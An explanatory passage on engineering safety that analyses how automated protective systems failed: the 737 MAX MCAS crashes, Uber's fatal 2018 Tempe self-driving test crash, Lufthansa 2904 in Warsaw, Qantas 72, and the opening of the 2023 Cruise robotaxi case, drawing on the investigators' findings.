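The Boeing 737 had such a cutout. If the stabilizer began to trim the nose down and the pilot pulled the column back, a switch opened and the trimming stopped. The pilot didn't have to diagnose the problem to trigger this interlock, since any pilot pulls back when the nose drops.

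Boeing fitted the 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, with larger engines mounted further forward on the wing. When the wing met the oncoming air at a steep angle, known as a high angle of attack, these engines produced extra lift ahead of the aircraft's centre of gravity, which tended to raise the nose. The control column then became easier to pull back, although certification rules required it to resist the pilot's pull in those conditions. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software in the flight control computer that trimmed the nose down at high angles of attack.

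In 2019 the FAA convened a panel of specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to review how it had certified the 737 MAX. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) traces MCAS to a problem in steep, tightening turns at high speed. Boeing extended it to low speeds during flight testing because the aircraft behaved unacceptably near a stall. The panel observed that MCAS used the stabilizer in a new way, to change how the control column felt.

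A pilot in a tightening turn, or flying slowly towards a stall, is already pulling the column back. With the ordinary cutout in place, that pull would have stopped MCAS every time it was needed, so Boeing's designers bypassed the cutout and let MCAS keep trimming however far back the pilot held the column.

Pilots could still stop MCAS in two ways. The electric trim switches on the control wheel interrupted it and moved the stabilizer the other way, and a pair of switches on the centre console cut the power to the trim motor. Unlike the column cutout, these methods required the pilot either to recognise the problem before using the console switches or to keep trimming for long enough with the wheel switches.

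Extending MCAS to low speed also made it stronger. Air flows over the tail with less force at low speed, so the stabilizer has to move further for the same effect. Boeing raised the limit of a single activation from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees. The high-speed version had also required a high g-force before it acted. Boeing dropped this condition because a slow approach to a stall can happen at normal g, so a high angle-of-attack reading was now enough to activate MCAS when the flaps were up and the autopilot was off.

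That reading came from one sensor. The aircraft had two, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time and did not compare it with the other. The rules for a modified aircraft require a manufacturer to examine each change and whatever the change affects. The sensors were the same as on the previous 737 and MCAS did not affect them, so they fell outside this requirement even though MCAS depended on them. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA extend its rules to cover existing parts that a change depends on.

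MCAS could also activate repeatedly. According to the FAA's summary of its review of the aircraft (FAA, 2020), MCAS reset when the pilot released the trim switch. If the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS trimmed the nose down again five seconds later. Each command moved the stabilizer a set amount from its current position, so several commands could move it further than the elevator could counter.

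### The four-second pilot

Boeing counted on the pilots to deal with a false activation. FAA guidance for test flights often allows 1 second to recognise a malfunction and 3 seconds to react. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees a second, so in that time it would travel

0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees,

which Boeing assumed a pilot could easily overcome.

A full MCAS activation moves the stabilizer 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees a second, which takes about 9.3 seconds. Undoing it takes 12.5 seconds, because with the flaps up the pilots' trim switches move the stabilizer at only 0.2 degrees a second. If a pilot lets MCAS finish, trims back for 3 seconds and releases the switch, he recovers 0.6 degrees and the stabilizer is still 1.9 degrees out of trim. MCAS starts again five seconds later, and if he responds the same way, the stabilizer ends up 3.8 degrees from where it began.

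The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the guidance on reaction times. The 3-second figure dates back to at least the 1960s, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. It also assumes test pilots, who know which malfunction is coming and how to respond. In NASA research, airline pilots took substantially longer to respond to abnormal events, even ones they expected. FAA studies of private pilots found delays of many seconds and sometimes minutes. Yet a manufacturer had to justify its assumed recognition time only if it was shorter than 1 second.

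Boeing had a warning in 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. Even the strengthened MCAS completes a full activation in 10 seconds. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported the simulator test in September 2020, after investigating the aircraft for 18 months.

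A probability estimate added to the confidence in the system. Boeing classed a false activation as "hazardous", so its probability had to be below 1 in 10 million. To meet this limit, the safety assessment multiplied the chance of a system failure by 1 in 1,000, the assumed chance that the aircraft would be flying at less common speeds or in less common manoeuvres. With that factor, a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 is low enough. The panel objected that the factor was meant to help choose flight tests, not for such a calculation. In both accidents, the false activations began during an ordinary climb after take-off.

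Boeing also did not identify MCAS as covered by the FAA's human-factors rule for cockpit equipment, so it did not test under that rule how crews would cope with the system.

### Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian Airlines 302

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board (Molloy 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*). Its left angle-of-attack sensor read about 21 degrees too high. From take-off, the captain's column shook, falsely warning of a stall, and his speed and altitude readings differed from the first officer's. MCAS began trimming the nose down once the crew had retracted the flaps. Over about six minutes, the captain trimmed it back up more than 20 times. He then handed the controls to the first officer, who trimmed in shorter bursts, and the nose dropped further with each MCAS activation until the aircraft dived.

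On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive on how crews should respond to repeated nose-down trim, including by using the console cutout switches.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019 with 157 people on board. Within a minute its left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, while the right one showed about 15. The Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report of April 2019 gives the stabilizer's position in degrees, based on flight recorder data. A lower figure means more nose-down trim.

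| Event | Stabilizer position afterwards |
|---|---|
| Crew retracts the flaps and the autopilot disconnects | 4.6 |
| MCAS trims nose-down for about 9 seconds | 2.1 |
| Pilots trim nose-up briefly | 2.4 |
| MCAS trims again until the pilots interrupt it | 0.4 |
| Pilots trim nose-up for longer, then use the console cutout switches | 2.3 |
| Over the next two and a half minutes the crew tries to trim by hand | 2.1 |
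| Electric trim works again and the pilots make two short nose-up inputs | 2.3 |
| MCAS trims for about 5 seconds | 1.0 |

The crew used the cutout switches as the directive required, but the stabilizer was still more than 2 degrees out of trim. Without the motor, they could move it only by turning a wheel beside their seats. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that the force needed to turn this wheel rises with speed and mistrim. The engines were still at take-off thrust, the aircraft had passed its maximum operating speed, and the first officer reported that the wheel was not working. The pilots then seem to have restored electric power to get their trim switches back, which also allowed MCAS to move the stabilizer again. The aircraft dived into the ground six minutes after take-off.

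### What the investigators blamed

The official inquiries all criticised the dependence on one sensor and the assumption about the pilots. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee listed nine contributing factors for Lion Air 610. Molloy summarises its view as a chain of events that Boeing started but that would not have ended in disaster without the other factors. Karmini and Mason (2019), in *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*, group the factors as design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems. In its final report of December 2022, Ethiopia's investigation bureau named MCAS's repeated nose-down commands as the most probable cause of the second crash and gave little weight to the crew's actions.

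The Joint Authorities Technical Review, which examined the plane's certification, found that Boeing did not consistently update the safety assessments as MCAS grew. The review's chairman, Christopher Hart, described the change as one from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system". The FAA knew of MCAS, but separate groups within it had received the information in fragments. The panel believed that if the FAA's technical staff had known the details, they would probably have demanded a special analysis, which would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator. Boeing had also removed the description of MCAS from the draft crew manual. As a result, the FAA board that decides what training pilots need was not fully aware of the system, and most pilots first heard of it after the Lion Air crash.

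The FAA had delegated much of the approval work to Boeing employees. The panel did not consider delegation unsafe, provided that the agency supervised it properly. But it found that the FAA had too few experienced engineers in its Boeing office and that some of the employees acting for the FAA had reportedly come under undue pressure.

The House committee's Democratic majority gave more attention to motive, blaming Boeing's haste to compete with the Airbus A320neo, its efforts to avoid simulator training for pilots who already flew the 737, and its withholding of information from the FAA and airlines. It also criticised the FAA for leaving the aircraft in service after the first crash. In December 2018, the FAA had estimated that without a fix the fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime.

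The flight recorders show the stabilizer moving against the pilots, and Boeing's certification documents contain the assumption about reaction times. The influence of commercial pressure on particular design decisions is harder to establish, and the committee inferred it largely from internal messages, contracts and interviews.

### What the crews and mechanics could have changed

Lion Air's aircraft should not have been flying. The day before, mechanics in Bali had fitted a second-hand sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated. The Indonesian investigators could not confirm that the mechanics had done the installation test properly. According to the FAA, Boeing's existing test would have caught the error.

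The same aircraft had flown with the faulty sensor the evening before the crash. MCAS pushed the nose down, but with help from a third pilot travelling in the cockpit, the crew used the console cutout switches and continued to Jakarta. The captain did not record the stick shaker activation or the use of the switches in the log. The mechanics treated the fault as an instrument problem, and the next crew took over an aircraft that had nearly gone out of control.

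Ethiopian Airlines had received the emergency directive four months before the crash. The NTSB, which took part in the inquiry because the aircraft was American-made, agreed with the Ethiopian bureau that MCAS was part of the probable cause. But in comments published after the final report, it argued that the crew could have recovered the aircraft by following existing procedures, which included reducing thrust and using electric trim to relieve the force on the control column before switching the trim off. It also said that the airline had not prepared its pilots adequately and that the bureau had neglected the crew's performance. The two agencies disagreed about why the sensor failed. The bureau blamed an electrical defect from the aircraft's manufacture, while the NTSB concluded that something, most likely a bird, had struck the sensor's vane and broken it off.

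These arguments show that better maintenance or quicker and fuller use of the trim switches could have prevented the crashes, but they do not justify the design assumption. Boeing also assumed, from FAA guidance, that a pilot will immediately trim away a heavy force on the column. The Joint Authorities Technical Review judged that the accident crews had not behaved that way. Both crews were dealing with a shaking column and conflicting instruments at the same time. MCAS is known to have acted on a false reading on three airline flights, and the only one that landed safely had an extra pilot in the cockpit. Three flights are too few to estimate a failure rate, but even HSE's figure of 1 operator failure in 10 demands would be far too high for a fault that can destroy an airliner.

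### The redesign

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019 and cleared it to fly again on 18 November 2020. By then its staff had spent more than 60,000 hours on the review. The FAA required changes to each part of MCAS that had contributed to the accidents:

- MCAS now uses both angle-of-attack sensors, and the software prevents a false reading from one of them from activating it.
- It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and cannot act again until the angle has returned to a low value.
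- It stops trimming while the elevator still has enough travel left for the pilots to control the aircraft.

MCAS can still trim against a pilot who is pulling the column back, as its purpose requires, but it can no longer prevent the pilot from overcoming it. Boeing also corrected an alert that should have warned all crews when the two sensors disagreed. By mistake, it had worked only on aircraft whose airlines had bought an optional indicator. Boeing revised or added eight emergency procedures, and pilots received new training. The sensor's manufacturer added a final independent check to its repair instructions, and airlines had to test both sensors on every aircraft before returning it to service.

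The FAA also began to require that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system, safe flight not depend on how quickly the pilots carry out a procedure. When Boeing and the FAA reviewed the rest of the system against this requirement, they found an extremely unlikely fault in the flight control computers that also needed prompt action from the pilots. Boeing added a monitor that compares the two computers and shuts off erroneous commands to the stabilizer.

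## Emergency braking switched off for a self-driving car: Tempe 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added its own sensors and driving software. An employee in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but she was looking at her phone. Two automatic protections could have braked the car in the employee's place, but Uber had switched one off and designed the other to hold back the brakes in this kind of emergency.

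The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's sensor data and video in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

### The two missing protections

Volvo sold the XC90 with City Safety, a system that warned the driver of an imminent collision and braked if the driver did not respond. It could detect pedestrians and cyclists. City Safety worked normally whenever a person was driving but shut off when the operator engaged Uber's software.

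Volvo and Uber gave two reasons for switching off City Safety. Their radars used the same frequencies, so each system might misread the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no way to prioritize commands if both systems signaled it to brake. Uber gave up City Safety because it interfered with the driving software, much as Boeing's designers had bypassed the column cutout on the 737 MAX because it interfered with MCAS. Both companies relied on a person to make up for the missing protection.

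Uber's software could brake in an emergency, but only within limits, which NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes. It could slow the car by at most 7 metres per second every second (7 m/s², or 0.71 g). The deceleration could also build up by no more than 5 m/s² each second, a limit of 5 m/s³ on what engineers call jerk. If preventing a collision required more than either limit, the software treated the situation as an emergency and followed three rules:

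1. For one second it suppressed the planned braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber called this "action suppression". The operator received no alert when it began.
2. If the danger remained after that second, and braking within the limits could now prevent a collision, the software braked as hard as the limits allowed.
3. If braking within the limits could not prevent a collision, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It did not brake hard just to reduce the force of the impact.

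Uber added the first rule because its unfinished software sometimes detected hazards that did not exist, and the company did not want the car to manoeuvre violently in response. Under the third rule, the car braked most gently when it could not avoid a collision.

The operator was Uber's main safeguard in an emergency. Uber's software gave the operator 1 second to react and did not signal when that second began. Boeing, by comparison, had assumed that pilots would need 4 seconds to recognise a fault and react.

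### The last 5.6 seconds

The software predicted an object's path from the object's class and tracking history. The class could be vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other", and usually indicated a likely goal. For example, the software expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. The tracking history was the list of places where the sensors had already detected the object.

Whenever the software changed an object's class, it discarded the object's history and treated it as new. It also assigned no goal to objects in the class "other", so it predicted that they would stay where they were. The NTSB timeline shows how this affected the predictions about Herzberg, who was walking from the car's left to its right.

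| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Radar detects her; no predicted path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | No history; stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | History discarded; stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Class unchanged; travelling along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | History discarded at each change; stationary or travelling along the left lane |
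| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | History discarded; stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Class unchanged; travelling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | History discarded; stationary and partly in the car's lane, so the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | History discarded; in the car's path, and steering around her is no longer possible. Action suppression begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
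| 0.02 | 39.0 | Bicycle | Operator turns the steering wheel |

A few successive positions would have shown that Herzberg was crossing the road. But each time the software reclassified her, it kept only her current position and predicted that she would stand still. When a classification lasted long enough to build up some history, the software combined that history with the goal of a vehicle or bicycle and predicted that she would travel along her lane. Neither prediction put her in front of the car. The software had been detecting her for 4.4 seconds before it recognised an emergency.

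The car's software never classified Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and could have predicted her path only by tracking her continuously as a pedestrian. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber trained them for it. The company's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

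The software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. It followed its rules, but they were wrong for an ordinary event on a city street, so this was a specification error.

### What braking could have achieved

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second. Based on the speeds in the timeline, it was about 22.3 metres from the point of impact. The calculations that follow leave out the car's slight slowing by then and any delay in the brakes. They also assume Herzberg was standing at the point of impact, although a slower car would have given her more time to walk clear.

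If the car had immediately braked at 7 m/s², its speed *v* on reaching her would have been given by

v² = 19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3 ≈ 60,

so *v* is about 7.8 metres per second, or 17 mph.

The jerk limit removes most of that benefit. If deceleration starts at zero and rises at 5 m/s³, the car loses 2.5*t*² metres per second in *t* seconds. It hits Herzberg after about 1.24 seconds at about 35 mph, having lost only 3.8 metres per second.

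| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact (mph) |
|---|---|
| 7 m/s² immediately (idealised) | 17 |
| Building up to 7 m/s² at 5 m/s³ (idealised) | 35 |
| Recorded in the crash | 39 |

Most of the recorded slowing happened because the software was preparing for a right turn at the next junction, not because of Herzberg.

Removing only action suppression would have changed little. The third rule would still have prevented hard braking, because the car could not have stopped in time within the software's limits. The alert would have sounded a second earlier, about when the operator looked up anyway.

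To stop in 22.3 metres, the car needed to brake at about 0.85 g. That was more than the software allowed, but less than the 0.92 g that the Tempe police found the car could achieve on that road. In principle, the brakes could barely have prevented a collision that the software treated as unavoidable, though a delay of a tenth of a second would have used up the margin.

The earlier errors mattered more than what happened in the final second. The car was about 48 metres from Herzberg 2.5 seconds before impact. If the software had predicted her path correctly at that point, braking within both of its limits would have stopped the car about 6 metres short of her.

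Volvo simulated what City Safety would have done, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. Even with no action by the driver, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations, because it slowed enough for her to walk out of its path. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

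Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. City Safety's stated limit for pedestrians was also 43 mph, almost exactly the car's speed. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, got a similar result when it drove the same model at the same speed on a closed course towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The NTSB concluded that a standard XC90 might have prevented the crash or at least made it less severe.

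### The operator and automation complacency

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the 39-minute trip. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. She last looked down about 6 seconds before the impact, for about 5 seconds. The road was lit and nothing blocked her view. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond.

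The investigators attributed the operator's distraction to automation complacency, people's tendency to monitor an automated system too little, typically because it rarely fails. She had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. Studies have found the same tendency in air traffic control, aviation and simulated industrial plants. People are also worse at detecting failures when failures are rarer.

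Complacency makes a human backup less independent of the software. If the operator pays less attention as the software improves, she is less likely to be watching when it fails, so multiplying the software's failure rate by a typical human failure rate will underestimate the danger.

Uber had also removed the second operator from its cars about five months before the crash. Until then, one operator had watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. A simpler tablet let one person do both jobs, so Uber could run more cars with the same staff. The change left nobody to notice a distracted driver, and it gave the driver a reason to look away from the road.

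The cars had cameras facing the driver, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings, and usually did so after someone reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

### Whether the operator should come first

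The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and insufficient protection against complacency as contributing causes, and attributed all three to the company's inadequate safety culture. The other contributing causes were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB included City Safety and action suppression in its findings but not in its statement of probable cause.

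This order is defensible because the operator knew that the rules banned phones, and an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Her inattention was also the last failure before the impact that someone could easily have corrected.

But the same investigators found that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and they called the operator's distraction a typical effect of complacency, which means the next operator may repeat it. The design decisions affected every car in the fleet and left one person's attention as the only protection against a prediction error. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, wrote in a concurring statement that the crash had been predictable except for its exact time and place. He accused Uber's managers of complacency too, for removing the second operator because the tests were going well.

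The board's order accurately describes the final failure but is a poor guide to preventing the next one. The board's six recommendations reflect this. They were addressed to federal and state authorities, the association of state vehicle administrators and Uber, and all concern how companies manage the risks of testing and how governments supervise it.

### False activations and missed ones

Action suppression addressed a real problem, which is that an automatic brake has to act on uncertain evidence. If it brakes on weak evidence, it will sometimes stop for a shadow, and if it waits for strong evidence, it will sometimes fail to stop for a person. Better sensors and software can reduce both errors, but in a given system, reducing one usually makes the other more common.

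False activations can outnumber real emergencies because emergencies are rare. Suppose a car's software assesses 1,000 objects an hour and misclassifies 1 in every 10,000 as an emergency. The car will brake unnecessarily once every 10 hours. If a real emergency occurs once in 1,000 hours, there will be 100 false activations for each real emergency.

Those false activations can hurt people. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's cars were in 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the Uber car. The NTSB does not report how many of these followed hard braking. Truck drivers have described emergency brakes that responded to guardrails or the shadow of an overpass, according to *NHTSA*, a news report in Land Line, the magazine of a truckers' association that opposes a braking mandate for trucks. US regulators have been investigating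 false braking on some Freightliner trucks since May 2023. They had received 18 complaints, some about trucks that had stopped completely in a traffic lane. Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates* describes a false activation that made a truck jackknife on a snowy Michigan highway. A protective response can also cause harm after a real collision, as in 2023, when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over.

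Waiting for more evidence before braking reduces false activations but leaves less distance to stop. At 43.2 mph, the car covered 19 of its last 22 metres before impact during the one second in which braking was suppressed. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay might be technically reasonable in unfinished software, but objected to combining it with a rule against braking when braking could only soften the impact.

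The risk of false activations is a reason to check a hazard before braking hard, but a weaker reason to withhold the brakes if the hazard is still there after a full second of checking. Uber could also have alerted the operator at the start of suppression without causing any violent braking. Frequent false alerts might have taught operators to ignore them, as the workers at the NRC's radiation facility learned to ignore their interlocks, but Uber provided no early alert even for real emergencies.

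### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018. By then it had made several changes:

- City Safety stayed on while Uber's software was driving. Uber moved its own radars to another frequency, and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command took priority.
- The software no longer suppressed braking, and it braked hard even when it could only reduce the force of a collision. The jerk limit rose from 5 to 20 m/s³.
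- The software kept an object's tracking history when its class changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks.
- Each car carried two operators again, and a camera system sounded a chime and notified a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds.
- A new safety department, separate from the development teams, took over operator training and operational safety.

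The first change shows that within nine months the companies solved both technical problems that had been the reasons for switching off City Safety. In the idealised calculation, raising the jerk limit would also have reduced the impact speed in Tempe from 35 mph to about 23 mph, with braking that builds up to 7 m/s² at 20 m/s³.

Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018. That version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, began braking more than 4 seconds before it, and avoided her. Uber ran this test itself, on a crash its engineers had already studied.

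Uber also told investigators that false alarms had not increased since it removed action suppression. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. A car braking at 7 m/s² stops in about 9 metres from 25 mph and 27 metres from 43 mph, so the slower car can collect more evidence before it has to brake. We can therefore infer little from Uber's result about how often the new software would brake falsely at the speed of the Tempe crash.

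### US rules in 2026

Switching off City Safety broke no federal standard, because none required automatic emergency braking. Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test a self-driving car with an operator inside. In 2019 the NTSB recommended that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, require every developer testing on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment, which the agency would then evaluate. Submission was voluntary at the time, and 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 held testing permits in California alone. In June 2019, 21 states had no rules for such tests.

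NHTSA later proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles, but withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). On the same day, the agency proposed brake rules for self-driving cars without pedals. These cars would have to meet the existing stopping distances, measured from the moment the software sends a braking command. The test would not assess the software's decision to brake, which is what failed in Tempe.

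Rules on emergency braking in ordinary cars have gone further. In May 2024 NHTSA issued FMVSS 127, a standard for new cars and light trucks. As National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* explains, these vehicles must be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph, detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and brake automatically for them at up to 45 mph. There are also tests to limit false activations, according to Jacob (2026) in *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031*. NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives a year. The carmakers' main trade group challenged it in court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since the following month.

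On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that in the agency's preliminary tests of 2025 models, braking systems struggled at high speeds and in low light. Safety advocates called the delay unnecessary. The 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts the proposal.

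NHTSA also concluded that companies that modify cars must not make them noncompliant with the standard, according to AftermarketNews' *NHTSA Issues New Standard for Automatic Emergency Braking*. A developer could presumably still replace a car's factory braking system if its own software passed the same tests.

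## Protective systems that acted on a false reading and blocked the safe response

A protective system can work as designed and still cause harm if it acts on false information, as MCAS did when one sensor failed. In Warsaw in 1993, an airliner ran off the runway after its landing logic withheld most of its braking for nine seconds. Off Western Australia in 2008, flight control computers pitched an airliner's nose down because false data indicated that its angle was dangerous. In San Francisco in 2023, a robotaxi hit a woman and then pulled over with her trapped underneath.

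### Warsaw: nine seconds without braking

Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 from Frankfurt, landed in Warsaw in heavy rain on 14 September 1993 with 70 people on board. It left the end of the runway at 72 knots, hit an embankment and caught fire. One of the pilots and a passenger died, and 51 people were seriously hurt. This account follows the *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994).

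The A320 has three means of stopping. Ground spoilers are panels on the wings that rise to destroy lift, which puts the aircraft's weight on its wheels. Thrust reversers turn the engines' thrust forwards, and the wheels have brakes. Spoilers at full angle or reverse thrust would be dangerous in the air, so the aircraft's logic allowed them only when it had evidence of a landing:

- The spoilers needed the shock absorbers of both main landing gears to be compressed, each by a load of at least 6,300 kg. Alternatively, the wheels on both sides had to be turning at more than 72 knots.
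- The reversers needed both shock absorbers to be compressed, with no alternative.
- The wheel brakes did not depend on the shock absorbers, but the wheels on both sides had to be turning fast enough. The commission puts this threshold at 72 knots in one passage and at 80% of a computed reference speed in another.

The crew had heard warnings of wind shear, an abrupt change in the wind, and added 20 knots to their approach speed, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. The tower had last reported a wind from ahead and to the right, but by touchdown the wind had swung round behind the aircraft, giving it a tailwind of about 18 knots, over its limit of 10. The pilot was banking about 3 degrees to the right to counter the crosswind, so the right wheels touched first.

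| Seconds after first contact | Distance along the 2,800-metre runway (m) | Ground speed (knots) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 | 170 | Right main wheels touch |
| 3 | 1,028 | 164 | Nose wheels touch |
| 4 | 1,113 | 164 | Pilot selects full reverse thrust |
| 9 | 1,525 | 154 | Left shock absorber compresses; spoilers and reversers unlock |
| 11 | 1,680 | 148 | Spoilers fully extended |
| About 13 | 1,830 | 136 | Wheel brakes begin to work |
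| 14 | 1,900 | 132 | Reversers reach full power |
| 31 | 2,800 | 72 | Aircraft leaves the runway |

The right side touched down early because the aircraft was banked, but the left side was late mainly because of the speed. The two shock absorbers together needed a load of 12.6 tonnes to compress, about a fifth of the aircraft's 58.9 tonnes. The wings were still producing so much lift that the left shock absorber did not compress until the airspeed had fallen to 136 knots. The spoilers would have destroyed this lift, but the control logic kept them retracted until enough weight was on the wheels.

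Turning wheels could also have triggered the spoilers, but a wheel spins up only if it grips the runway. The left wheels were either in the air or touching too lightly, and water several millimetres deep reduced the grip further. Even after the left shock absorber compressed, the wheels took about 4 more seconds to turn fast enough for the brakes.

The commission attributed the accident to the crew's decisions. The crew landed too fast and too far along the runway, although their cockpit displays showed a tailwind and they could still have abandoned the landing. Their extra ground speed increased their stopping distance by about 40%. The commission added that the aircraft's design had limited their use of the brakes, and that the manual did not explain how to calculate the landing distance at the higher speed it permitted.

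### Qantas 72: the second spike

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 with 315 people on board, was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when it suddenly pitched nose-down. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011), the nose dropped to about 8.4 degrees below the horizon and the aircraft lost 650 feet. The nose-down command lasted less than 2 seconds, but the movement threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. A second, weaker pitch-down followed 2 minutes and 41 seconds later, and the aircraft lost another 400 feet.

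At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously. At least 60 passengers had been seated without their seat belts fastened. The crew diverted to Learmonth, Western Australia, and landed safely.

The A330's flight control computers lower the nose automatically when the angle of attack becomes too high, because the wing would otherwise stall. Unlike MCAS, they did not rely on a single source for this angle. Three separate units, called air data inertial reference units, each supplied a value, and the computers processed the three as follows:

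1. When all three values agreed, the computers used the average of the first and second.
2. If the first or second value strayed far from the other two, the computers stopped using the live readings and used a stored value for 1.2 seconds.
3. When the 1.2 seconds were over, they went back to the live readings.

This filter handled a single brief error well. But on flight 72 the first unit sent repeated false values, or spikes. A spike that came 1.2 seconds after an earlier one could arrive just as the stored value expired. The later spike then entered the calculation as if it were real. The other two units worked normally throughout the flight.

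The bureau concluded that many of the spikes arose when the faulty unit's processor attached the label of one measurement to the value of another. The unit sent these values as valid, and its self-tests could not detect this kind of error. The investigators never established what triggered the fault. They judged a software bug, vibration and electromagnetic interference unlikely, and lacked the evidence to confirm or rule out a high-energy particle striking a chip.

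Taking the middle of the three values would have handled the spikes better than averaging the first two. Suppose the true angle is 2 degrees and the first unit briefly reports 50. The average of the first two values is 26 degrees, but the middle value is still 2. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) describes voting of this general kind as the main defence against random data errors in aircraft. Three channels make the same calculation, and the two that agree outvote the third.

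Voting fails when two channels share a fault and outvote the correct one. To address this danger, an FAA rule for the Airbus A318 through A321 required new computers or software that could better detect blocked angle-of-attack sensors, including several blocked at once. The FAA warned that the protection could otherwise activate by mistake and keep pushing the nose down.

When Airbus developed the A330's filter in 1991 and 1992, peer reviews, a formal safety assessment, simulations and tests all missed the gap in it. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau classed the pitch-down as "hazardous" rather than "catastrophic", and noted that it was the only such case in more than 28 million flight hours. That is within the rate permitted for certification, though a single event gives only a rough estimate of how often such events occur.

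The fault in the data unit was also rare, with three known occurrences in 128 million hours of operation. One of the other two affected the same unit on the same aircraft in 2006 but did not cause a pitch-down. Airbus redesigned the filter, and the manufacturer of the unit improved its ability to detect faulty transmissions.

### San Francisco: the car that pulled over

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman on a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her into the path of an empty driverless car owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked, hit her, ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped. Then it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

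Cruise hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to review its dealings with regulators, and an engineering consultancy, Exponent, to find the technical cause. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timelines in their reports and drew the safety lessons that both firms considered outside their task.

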